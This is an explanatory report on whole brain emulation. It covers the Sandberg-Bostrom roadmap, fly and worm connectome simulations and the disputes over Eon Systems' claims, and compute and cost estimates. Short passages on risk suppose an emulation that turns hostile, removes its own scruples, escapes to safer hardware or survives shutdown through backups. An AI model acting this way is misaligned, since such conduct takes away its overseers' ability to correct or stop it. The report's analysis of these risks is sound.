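# Full brain simulation as AI: would it be a powerful partner or a lethal adversary?

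## What a full brain simulation is and why it might be a partner or a threat

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making a mind in software by copying one that already exists. Engineers would record the structure of a particular brain in fine detail and build a computer model faithful enough to think, learn and act as that brain would. Popular writing often calls this "uploading". Nobody has done it for a human, and according to the physician Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, no existing model of any animal's brain is fully accurate.

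If a full brain simulation worked, it would be an artificial intelligence with a human origin. It might have the original person's knowledge, loyalties and grudges, and it would run on a machine that somebody owns.

### Simulation and emulation

A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. Neurons signal to one another at junctions called synapses, and a single neuron may have thousands of them. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. This map alone is not enough to produce a mind, because synapses differ in strength and change with use. The update rules are the local rules by which a brain's state changes from one moment to the next. They include the slower processes by which experience changes neurons and synapses over seconds to weeks.

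A brain simulation is any computer model of nervous tissue, whether or not it behaves like the original. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reserves the stricter term "emulation" for a model that has all the relevant properties of the original and reproduces its internal causal processes as well as its outward behavior.

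They also put the difference in symbols. Let x(t) stand for the state of the brain at time t, I for what comes in through the senses and O for what comes out as behaviour. One rule, f, turns the present state into the next one, and another, g, turns the state into behaviour:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A computer model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting point, its outputs match the brain's within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f under a one-to-one matching of their states. A clever choice of G then cannot explain why the outputs match.

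Taken strictly, this standard would rule out brains. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that two runs from almost identical starts drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model would say things the original person might well have said, though it would not predict what that person will actually say.

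*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far less information than its writer's brain. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The field uses these terms more loosely. Schons classes large language models as brain simulations in his guide, but in *Building Brains on a Computer* he denies that they are brain simulators, since their architecture is so unlike a brain's. By the definition above, they are not brain simulations, because nobody built them as models of nervous tissue.

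### The three steps of the 2008 roadmap

The first step is to scan the brain, and the method Sandberg and Bostrom consider most practical destroys it. After death, technicians preserve the tissue by freezing or chemical fixation, cut it into pieces, and image every piece. The finest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across or thinner, and the workshop's consensus was that the images would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes can do this, but they show shape far better than chemistry. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, and keeps chemical labels in place.

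A scan of dead tissue also misses any information the brain held only as ongoing activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation to have amnesia for the time just before the scan. They doubt it would lose more than that, since people have recovered from comas and from near-drownings in cold water that temporarily stopped brain activity.

The next step, translation, turns the images into a model. Software aligns the slices, removes noise, traces each neuron from one image to the next, and identifies synapses and cell types. It must then estimate properties the images don't show directly, such as how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires, and put them into equations for how neurons behave. In 2008 it was an open question whether function could be inferred from structure in this way. Zanichelli and colleagues still call it unsolved, so they include recordings from living brains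 alongside the scan. Nobody expects to record every neuron in a living mammal soon, so the group proposes learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where far more complete measurement is possible, and using those rules to help build emulations of larger brains, including human ones.

The third step is to run the model. A computer holds the state of every neuron and synapse in memory. It recalculates these states at least a thousand times per simulated second and passes signals between its processors.

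All three steps depend on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail the finer physics doesn't matter. A programmer can emulate an old computer without modelling the currents in its chips, because only the bits matter. If brains have no such level, whole brain emulation is not feasible. Most people at the workshop guessed that the right level lies somewhere between networks of simple spiking neurons and the chemistry inside parts of each cell.

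The roadmap also hypothesises that builders would need to know the brain's parts and local rules, but would need little understanding of the whole. This matters for safety because a team could create a working mind without knowing how it produces a thought. *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that emulations might instead be easier to understand than other AI, because people have so much experience of understanding people. Both could be true, since the team would know its emulation roughly as people know a colleague, without knowing how the colleague's brain works.

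### From an emulation to a complete AI system

A running brain model may still be unable to do anything. A complete AI system perceives, remembers, learns and acts over long periods without people filling in missing functions. A simulated brain lacks several of these abilities until someone supplies them.

A full brain simulation needs a body of some kind, or at least a source of sensation. Sandberg and Bostrom describe two arrangements: a simulated body in a virtual world with links to the real one, or a physical robot body that exchanges signals with the brain model. A crude version of either would do for a short test but not for longer runs, since people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Even a good body might not work at first, because some learned control of movement is stored in the spinal cord. If the scan leaves the cord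 out, the emulation might have to spend what would feel like months nearly paralysed while it retrains with a generic one.

Learning is the harder requirement. The small protrusions that carry many synapses can change within hours or days, and branches of neurons grow and retract over months. A model that leaves all this out is a frozen emulation, whose connection strengths never change, so it cannot learn or form lasting memories. It might answer questions well for an afternoon and still be useless for doing a job or conspiring against people. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models partly by the timescale over which they can learn, from none through seconds and days to years. Schons counts full growth and pruning of connections among the minimum requirements for a faithful emulation.

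An emulation's influence also depends on its means of acting. In a virtual room with no outside connection, it can affect the world only through the people who talk to it. With a network connection, a bank account or a robot arm, the same mind could act more directly. Whoever runs the emulation decides which of these it has, at least at first.

### What software adds to a mind

An emulated person would start with roughly human abilities, which on their own are neither very useful nor very frightening. Any greater usefulness or danger would come from running as software.

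Copying is the largest of them. The owner of one emulated engineer can start a second, with all the same skills, for the price of the hardware. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a report in Oxford's research archive, refers to "copyable human capital", and Sandberg and Bostrom think the economic effects could be immense. A thousand copies of a careful researcher could each try a different approach to the same disease, but copies of someone with a plan to seize power would be conspirators who already knew how the others thought. Any unnoticed flaw in the original would also be in every copy.

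An emulation's speed would depend on its hardware. Early emulations may well run slower than a living brain, but later ones could run faster, and a fast one might think through a week's problem in an afternoon. That speed would make it more useful in an emergency, but also more dangerous as an opponent. The speed of light limits how fast an emulation spread across distant processors could run. A signal takes at least a millisecond or so to cross a brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom put the processors of a real-time emulation no more than 300 kilometres apart. By the same arithmetic, an emulation running a thousand times faster would have to fit within 300 metres.

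A backup lets an emulation survive a fire or a failed experiment. Backups would make a partner more dependable, but they would also make an adversary very hard to get rid of, because switching off one machine leaves the stored copy intact.

An emulation could also be edited. Sandberg and Bostrom mention simulated drugs and brain stimulation as ways of putting signals directly into the model. An emulation might welcome such a treatment for depression, but its owner might use the same access to remove its objections to an order, and an emulation that could edit itself might remove its own scruples. Early edits would probably be clumsy if the builders understand the brain's parts better than the whole.

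Finally, an emulation's file can be stolen. Sandberg and Bostrom include firewalls and encryption among the services that the surrounding software could provide, which would be needed only if someone might try to break in. A thief who copies a willing partner gets its skills without its consent, and the original may never find out. An emulation could also move to safer hardware when its own was under attack, but a hostile one could escape the same way.

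### Four outcomes

Suppose a company emulates an experienced vaccine researcher who agreed to it before she died. Her case could go in at least four directions.

1. The emulation is a willing partner. It shares the aims of the people it works with, can refuse a task, and goes on being trustworthy as it learns and as its copies diverge.
2. Its owner uses or abuses it. The company runs hundreds of copies without rest, resets each one when it complains, and edits out the wish to stop.
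3. It becomes a hostile mind. It comes to want people harmed or overruled, whether because of something in the original person, an error in the model, or how people have treated it, and it acts on that wish.
4. The result is lethal without hostility. Copies take over so much work that people lose their income and their say in what happens, or a government orders obedient copies to design weapons.

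These can overlap or follow one another. The same owner could abuse an emulation, which harms the emulation itself, and misuse it to harm other people. An emulation that began as a partner could turn hostile after years of resets.

Emulations might keep human motives, which is a reason for both hope and fear. 80,000 Hours thinks an emulation of an entire brain is more likely to keep motives similar to the original's than other kinds of AI are to have familiar goals. But it adds that those motives might not survive in such an alien environment, and that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel" anyway. Its profile also warns that people who neither age nor die could lock in a society's values for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian government. That could happen even if the emulations meant no harm.

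Whether an emulation is conscious matters for how people ought to treat it but does not determine what it can do. *Can software suffer? (2014)*, a publisher's summary of a paper by Sandberg, lists some of the problems: whether emulations can suffer, when it is right to stop or revive one, and what it means to end one version while others go on running. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly separate ability from experience in their scale of success, where an emulation that can hold down a human job requires no strong metaphysical assumptions, and one that has experiences requires more. A faithful emulation of a person who would have resented captivity will behave resentfully and may act on that resentment, whether or not it feels anything.

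### What can serve as evidence

No one can test a human emulation, so all the evidence on whether it would be a partner or a threat is indirect. Experiments on simulated worms, fish, flies and pieces of mammalian brain show how much behaviour a model can reproduce, but these animals have nothing like human politics. Calculations of cost and computing power, and forecasts based on them, help estimate how soon an emulation might run and how many could run at once. Theoretical arguments about motives, copies and the order in which technologies arrive are only as good as their premises. Studies of people show how power, isolation and brain injury affect the kind of mind an emulation would copy. AI companions and agents already in use are not emulations of anyone, but they show how people befriend AI, put it to work and sometimes lose control of it.

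## Experiments: what simulated brains have done so far

No experiment has yet produced a whole brain emulation of any animal. Researchers have built only simulations, ranging from a worm's few hundred neurons to networks as large as the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Fidelity, meaning how closely a model matches the original brain in behaviour and inner workings over a stated length of time, is much harder to measure than size. It matters more here, because a model that doesn't resemble a brain provides little evidence about an emulated mind.

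### The worm

Many modellers start with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons and over 5,000 synapses, according to *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot*, a study that used a simulated worm nervous system to steer a robot.

*OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) described an international open-science project to find out how the worm's behaviour arises from its physiology. The software is modular, so contributors can change one part when better data arrive. A 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how the project joined c302, a framework for modelling the worm's neurons, to Sibernetic, a simulation of its soft body moving through fluid or gel. BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also simulates brain, body and surroundings in one loop, and its worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical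 much as real worms do. The 2026 review *From small brains to smart machines* describes a model of this type, in which nerve activity makes muscles contract and move the body, and suggests that it could replace some slow experiments on live animals.

Crawling towards food is a small part of what a worm does. Researchers have had a complete map of the worm's wiring for decades but still have no fully accurate model of its brain. The fly models show more clearly what such a map leaves out.

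### The fly: predictions from wiring alone

A fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. In 2024 FlyWire, a project led from Princeton, published a connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with about 50 million synaptic connections. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned that map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons.

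They used one of the simplest plausible models of a neuron, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model. Each neuron behaves like a bucket with a small hole in it. Input from other neurons fills the bucket while the contents leak away, and if the level reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the bucket empties. In symbols:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms, and dg/dt = −g / 5 ms.

Here v is the neuron's voltage, which rests at −52 millivolts, and g is the input still acting on it. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by an amount w:

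w = ± (number of synapses from that neuron) × 0.275 mV.

The sign of w depends on the upstream neuron's neurotransmitter, the chemical it releases at its synapses. w is positive if the transmitter excites the next cell and negative if it inhibits it. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. The synapse counts come from the map, software predicts each neuron's transmitter, and the other constants come from earlier work on flies. The 0.275 millivolts is the only free parameter, and nobody trained the network to do any task.

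To get a prediction, the researchers made the sugar-sensing neurons at the tip of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fire 100 times a second. Activity spread wherever the wiring carried enough excitation. In every run it reached MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis when a hungry fly tastes sugar. When the researchers kept the same mix of connection strengths but shuffled them at random, MN9 fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depends on this fly's particular wiring.

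Another of the model's predictions contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e helps attract flies to low levels of salt. In the simulation, these neurons suppressed extension of the proboscis unless the sugar signal was strong. When the researchers switched the neurons on with light in live flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but still accepted a solution twenty times stronger.

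### The 91% and 95% figures

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, builds on this model. The company claims on its website that the model matched the real fly's neural responses with 91% accuracy. Fanatical Futurist (2026) put the figure at 95% and described it as accuracy in predicting motor behaviour.

The paper supports 91%. Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, and 91% of them agreed.

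The 95% probably comes from one large experiment within that total. The team used light to switch on each of 106 types of neuron from the brain's main feeding region in live flies, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

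Only 14 of these 106 cell types lift the proboscis, so someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 92 out of 106, or 87%. The model did much better than that on the 14 types, finding 10 of them, but the headline percentage doesn't show this. Shiu and colleagues also report the accuracy without this experiment, which is 84%.

Each prediction concerned a narrow question, such as whether a particular neuron responds to water or whether silencing another stops the fly from extending its proboscis. The tests covered feeding and grooming the antennae. A score of 91% on such questions doesn't mean that the model reproduces 91% of a fly's behaviour, let alone 91% of its brain.

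Some of the model's wrong predictions show the method's limits. One cell type, Phantom, lifts the proboscis in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by quieting a neuron that normally suppresses feeding. Every neuron in the model is silent until it receives input, so Phantom has no activity to quiet. Another type, Usnea, seems to need neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can act at a distance from any synapse, and the model has none. Shiu and colleagues cite studies that found the same problem in worms, where anatomy alone is a poor predictor of how activity spreads through the nervous system.

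### Eon Systems' fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon released a video of a virtual fly that follows taste cues towards banana slices, stops to groom dust off itself, and eats. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Futurism quoted his co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as writing that "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" drove the behaviour.

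Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a much more modest technical account. The brain was essentially the model Shiu and colleagues had already published, and the body was NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads the firing of a few output neurons and moves the body. Most of these output neurons are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

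| Behaviour | What the brain model supplied | What Eon's team added |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | Sugar-sensing neurons excite MN9 | A rule that treats MN9's firing as feeding |
| Grooming | Touch-sensing neurons excite descending neurons for grooming | Software that moves the legs |
| Turning | Two types of descending neuron fire | A hand-chosen conversion from firing rate to turning |
| Walking | One type of descending neuron sets the speed | A leg controller that had learned to imitate real flies |
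| Seeing | Almost nothing that affects behaviour | A separate model of the fly's visual system |

The connectome thus helped determine when the fly turned, groomed or ate, while other software computed the movements of its six legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable shortcut for a demonstration, but Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a real fly. The company advertises "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning" on its website, which contradicts its technical account.

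Eon also published code, but only for the brain model, which was already available from the 2024 paper. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body.

Neuroscientists and brain emulation enthusiasts objected. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge, in a report reproduced by Techyes, that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain because it lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. This is partly unfair, since the model does use predicted neurotransmitters and uses synapse counts as a proxy for connection strength, though nobody measured the strengths themselves. Another critic in the same report said that "the fly does not fly" and complained that Eon still hadn't explained the 91%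 figure.

The LessWrong forum essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could control a body without a model of the nerve cord. It also asks whether the simulation showed any known sign of working memory, such as the ring of activity that tracks a fly's heading. Criticism from Carboncopies is more awkward for Eon, because the foundation is devoted to brain emulation. Its article *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warns of "Science by Press Release" and calls for agreed definitions and measures of success.

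### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington responded with an experiment, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly body. They fed signals from the fly's 148 body sensors into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They also added an artificial neural network, the decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. They trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the movements of real walking flies.

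The creature walked very realistically, although its brain came from an animal without legs and had only 302 neurons, fewer than the motor neurons that control a fly's legs. Brunton and colleagues call the result scientifically meaningless. They meant to show that a good enough training method can produce lifelike behaviour from the wrong brain. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, because the decoder did all the learning.

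In the published assessment, one of the journal's reviewers thought the main purpose of *The digital sphinx* was to dispel Eon's claims. But the paper's system and Eon's aren't equivalent. Eon's team chose its conversions by hand instead of training a decoder on the brain's output, and Shiu and colleagues had good independent evidence for the feeding circuit. The paper's objection is strongest for walking, where we can learn very little about the brain model from the realistic leg movement in Eon's video.

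### The male fly: video games and a stricter test

The 2024 connectome covered only the brain, but two newer ones, a female and a male, also include the nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the male map on 3 September 2026, after a decade of work led by the Janelia Research Campus with Google's help. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. AI traces the neurons through the microscope images, but people still spend years checking the result.

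Four days later, software engineers were demonstrating the male connectome "being trained to play Doom", as well as Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A fly has no circuit for a game controller, so somebody has to choose which neurons receive the picture and which control the buttons, and training then has to adjust something until the score improves. Such a demonstration can show that a network with a fly's wiring can be part of a game-playing program. To show that the wiring helps, the engineers would have to train a scrambled connectome the same way and compare the scores. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the wiring more naturally, as the architecture of a controller that moves a simulated fly's body, but good movement alone wouldn't show that the wiring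 helps either.

Muñoz Arias (2026) made that kind of comparison, without games or a trained decoder, in *The cyborg fly*, a preprint of 25 November. He ran the female and male connectomes in simulated bodies, with a fixed link from motor neurons to joints and the same simple neurons that Shiu and colleagues used. He then repeated the tests with networks he had scrambled to different degrees.

Several behaviours did come from the wiring. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis in every run with either connectome. When something pushed a leg joint, the leg pushed back. This reflex still worked in 39 of 40 tests in which Muñoz Arias replaced the fly's muscles with various motors and artificial muscles. In the male, a dark disc expanding on one side triggered a take-off signal. Feeding still worked when Muñoz Arias swapped connections between neurons of the same type, but failed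 or nearly failed when he shuffled the number of synapses on each connection.

The wiring alone couldn't keep the fly upright. With all six legs on the ground, the fly failed to coordinate them and tipped over, and in free flight it tumbled within a quarter of a second. Muñoz Arias got the fly to keep walking and flying only by adding engineered controllers, which the simulated brain could then steer.

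He also rebuilt an experiment by Minnick and colleagues, who had reported that a simulated fly could find food by smell and that flies with shuffled wiring could not. In his version, the intact fly reached an average of 22.8 out of 32 food sources. When he switched off one hand-written rule, which slowed the legs on the side with the stronger smell, the score dropped to 1.9, no better than random wandering. The brain model supplied only one number, a rating of how attractive the smell was. Once he fixed that number at +1, a fly with shuffled wiring found food as well as the intact one did.

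This preprint has a single author, Muñoz Arias, who had to guess some details of the earlier experiment. His version didn't reach the earlier experiment's score of about 30. He also used only five scrambled networks at each level, so a single result could look specific to the real wiring by chance one time in three. Even so, the preprint separates what a fly connectome does from what engineers add to it more carefully than any other work so far.

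The comparison between the two flies also bears on the hope of copying a particular individual. A touch on the antenna made the male back away if he was standing still, while the female didn't react. Some of the differences in their behavior came from gaps in the female's map, and others from real differences in wiring. With only one animal of each sex, nobody can yet distinguish any individual character flies may have from sex differences or mistakes in the reconstruction.

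### Mouse and human scale

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has a complete map of its connections, so modellers have to infer most of the wiring from samples and averages. The Allen Institute cites models of particular regions, such as one of 230,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex.

In 2025 researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model had nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, about sixty times as many neurons as the male fly map. But it had no eyes, muscles or brainstem, so it produced no behaviour to compare with a mouse's, and nobody could run the kind of test on it that Shiu and colleagues ran on the fly.

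The largest network is at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, where Markus Diesmann's team uses JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team showed the machine can run a network of 20 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion connections, as many as in the human cortex. The team next aims to combine existing models of smaller brain regions at that scale.

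Diesmann argues that size matters in itself because large networks do things that small ones can't. Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, replies that simulating a network as large as a brain doesn't amount to simulating the brain. Both can be right, since some activity may appear only in very large networks, but a large network with the wrong connections won't be anyone's brain. Nobody has mapped a human brain, so the Jülich network can't have the connections, memories or character of any particular person.

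The fly models are better evidence for judging an emulated mind than the Jülich network, although they have about a hundred thousand times fewer neurons. Their wiring comes from real animals, and researchers can check the models' predictions against live flies.

### Models that learn from brain scans

Stanford University is trying a different approach, in which an AI model learns to predict brain activity without a map of the neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on 2 November that researchers plan to scan roughly 100 people for around 140 hours each over five years, about 14,000 hours in total. Private donors are funding the work, and Stanford declined to disclose the amount.

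The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten research campaigns. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team records their brain activity with two kinds of scanner in turn. A powerful MRI machine measures blood flow and oxygen to show where activity occurs, and a second scanner measures the brain's magnetic fields to show how activity unfolds over time.

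The resulting model might predict very well how a person's visual cortex will respond to a film. But each point in an MRI image blends the activity of many neurons, and the model could match the brain's outputs without having what Sandberg and Bostrom call the same internal rules. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such predictive models will even help them understand how brains work, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported.

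*Noema* (Adeli, 2026), an early example that appeared on 1 December, presents a single model that predicts how the brain responds to an image and fills in missing activity from partial recordings. A researcher can alter the activity it predicts for one visual region and see how its predictions for other regions change. The simulated responses matched the relationships between regions in real scans more closely than a simpler statistical method did. Adeli suggests using Noema to screen ideas before testing them on people. It is a useful laboratory tool, but it covers only vision and is far from a complete AI system.

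### Why most of these models are frozen

The fly models barely count as emulations, but like a frozen emulation, they have exactly the same connections after an hour of simulated experience as they had at the start. In Shiu and colleagues' equations, the strength of a connection, w, never changes. Eon says that learning, hormones and internal state are "largely missing" from its fly, and Muñoz Arias also left out learning.

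A connectome records a dead animal's neural wiring at a single moment. It may show 40 synapses from one neuron to another, but it can't show whether there were 30 the day before, or what experience would have raised the number to 50. To find the rules by which synapses change, researchers have to watch circuits in living animals.

Learning could also make an inaccurate model worse. Before Muñoz Arias made two corrections to the female fly's network, a smell could set off self-sustaining activity in about 7,900 neurons. Many learning rules strengthen connections between neurons that fire together, and such a rule might have made the error permanent.

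The training in the digital sphinx did not get around this, because it changed the decoder, not the worm's synapses. Januszewski and Jain describe a more relevant study, in which a team led by Columbia University combined the connectome of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to model how that circuit learns to predict sensory signals. Google has also helped release early data that combine the structure and activity of a single young zebrafish's brain. Such data might help reveal how wiring relates to function.

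### What the experiments establish about danger or friendliness

Experiments so far establish very little about whether a simulated brain would be a partner or an adversary. Loyalty and hostility both require lasting goals and some memory of how others have behaved. The simulated flies don't even have hunger. A live fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has eaten, but the model by Shiu and colleagues doesn't represent an empty stomach, so the same sugar signal produces much the same response every time. The simulated fly can't come to want something over the course of a day or resent the person running the program.

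Januszewski and Jain expect the male and female fly connectomes to help explain courtship and aggression, and someone may eventually simulate a fly that fights. Even such a simulation would be poor evidence about whether an emulated person would resent captivity or seek power.

The fly and worm experiments offer a practical lesson for testing an early human emulation. In the digital sphinx and in Muñoz Arias's rebuilt food search, the impressive behaviour came from parts that engineers had added. An incomplete human emulation would probably need added parts too, perhaps for speech or memory. If it seemed kind and cooperative, that might be due to the speech software and not the brain model. Scrambling the brain model to see whether the kindness disappears wouldn't show which was responsible. In the rebuilt food search, a hand-written rule did the steering, but shuffling the wiring still cut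 the fly's score from 22.8 to 6.2 because it shrank the one number that the rule took from the brain. Testers would learn more by replacing the brain model's signals to the speech software with fixed ones. If the kindness remained, the software was probably producing it.

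## Calculations and forecasts: when a human emulation could run, how fast and at what cost

An emulation's main advantages over the person it came from would be that it could be copied and run faster, and hardware limits both. How powerful a first emulation could be therefore depends on the size of the scan, the number of chips the model needs, their price, and how many of them exist when it first runs. The date also matters, because an emulated person would be a less valuable partner and a less frightening opponent if other AI systems had already passed human ability.

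### Scanning and tracing a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues work out the size of a scan in which each image point, or voxel, is 10 nanometres across. A cubic millimetre of tissue contains 10^15 such voxels, a typical human brain fills about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and each voxel takes two bytes:

10^15 × 1.2 million × 2 bytes = 2.4 × 10^21 bytes, or 2.4 zettabytes.

Raw images of a human brain would take up an estimated 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, depending on the brain's volume. Images of a mouse brain would take up about one exabyte, roughly 2,400 times less. Software can already compress such images by up to 128 times. The finished human wiring diagram would take up perhaps a few petabytes, about a millionth of the size of the raw images.

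Imaging a human brain within a year would take thousands of microscopes. The fastest electron microscopes record up to 200 million voxels a second, and at that rate one machine would need about 190,000 years. Expansion microscopy is currently slower. One method images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, so a single microscope would need about 900,000 years. Other light microscopes collect voxels 56 times as fast, but not yet at a fine enough resolution. If engineers could reach that speed at the resolution needed, 16,000 microscopes might scan a brain in a year. At about 250,000 dollars each, they would cost 4 billion dollars.

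Tracing the neurons could cost far more than imaging them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from 16,500 dollars for the original worm connectome to about 100 dollars in recent work on young zebrafish. At 100 dollars each, tracing a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost 8.6 trillion dollars, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of small animals. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to trace neurons is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. People had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

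AI is quickly making this checking cheaper. One system, PATHFINDER, sped up checking 84-fold on high-quality images, according to its developers. Other groups still need to confirm that result on other kinds of data. Even if the whole $8.6 trillion cost fell by the same factor, it would still be about $100 billion.

The scan also destroys the brain, so it can't be repeated. If a laboratory later found that it had missed an important chemical label, that information about the person would be lost. A careful team would therefore practise on complete mouse brains first. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

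### How much computing an emulation needs

A detailed estimate from 2026 covers the cost of running an emulation. Its author had an AI model write most of the supporting calculations. The results are rough, but the main steps are simple enough to check.

The calculation starts from the more detailed of two kinds of brain model that Zanichelli and colleagues consider. Each neuron has five compartments with their own voltages, and each synapse becomes briefly weaker or stronger with use. The computer updates everything 10,000 times per simulated second, and one update of one synapse takes about 8 arithmetic operations:

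170 trillion synapses × 10,000 updates × 8 operations = 1.36 × 10^19 operations a second.

The neurons add about 2%, bringing the total to 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. Analysts often measure AI hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of work. Its advertised speeds are much higher, but they depend on circuits for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which are little help with scattered signals between neurons. An emulation would need about 209,000 H100s for the arithmetic alone.

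Moving the data would be a much bigger problem. Before a chip can update a synapse, it has to fetch about 16 bytes from memory. Doing this for every synapse 10,000 times a second means reading 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. An H100 reads about 3 trillion bytes a second, so the emulation would need 9 million of them to read the data fast enough.

Fortunately, nearly all of those updates are a waste of effort. An average neuron may fire only about once a second, and between signals its synapses merely drift back towards rest in a predictable way. The program can leave each synapse alone until a signal arrives, then calculate in one step how far it has drifted. It can also store many of the numbers less precisely. With these savings, about 10,000 chips could do the arithmetic, even after doubling the workload to allow for learning. (The 2026 estimate gives 5,000, but it appears to count the saving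 from lower precision twice.)

Storage is harder to reduce, because the computer must hold every synapse's state in memory even when the synapse is idle. With the extra information that learning requires, this comes to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so an emulation would need about 44,000 of them. The central estimate is lower because it assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses. That would reduce the total to about 2 petabytes, or 25,000 chips, rounded to 20,000 in the estimate.

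The central figure assumes that engineers can delete a large share of a person's synapses and still have the same person, but nobody has tested such deletion on a realistic brain model.

Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that memory and the links between chips limit simulations of mammalian brains more than arithmetic does. By their figures, a model of a mouse brain's 70 million neurons needs about 10^14 operations a second, which one modern chip can supply. But it also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a newer chip than the H100, has 288 gigabytes. The model would therefore need four to seven of these chips for their memory, and most of their arithmetic capacity would go unused.

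### Price, numbers and speed

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario from 2025, puts the world's AI computing at 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. One percent of that could run 50 emulations at 20,000 chips each.

| Assumption | Memory | H100-equivalents per emulation | Cost per hour | Emulations on 1% of the world's AI computing, end of 2027 |
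|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every synapse | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 25 |
| Delete many weak synapses | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 50 |
| Delete most synapses | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 |

Each of these emulations would probably run at between one and five times human speed. Each simulated second requires 10,000 updates, so the computer has 100 microseconds per update when running in real time. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to calculate their next state. At five times human speed, it has 20 microseconds per update, which leaves 9 for exchanging signals with other chips. At ten times human speed, it has 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone takes.

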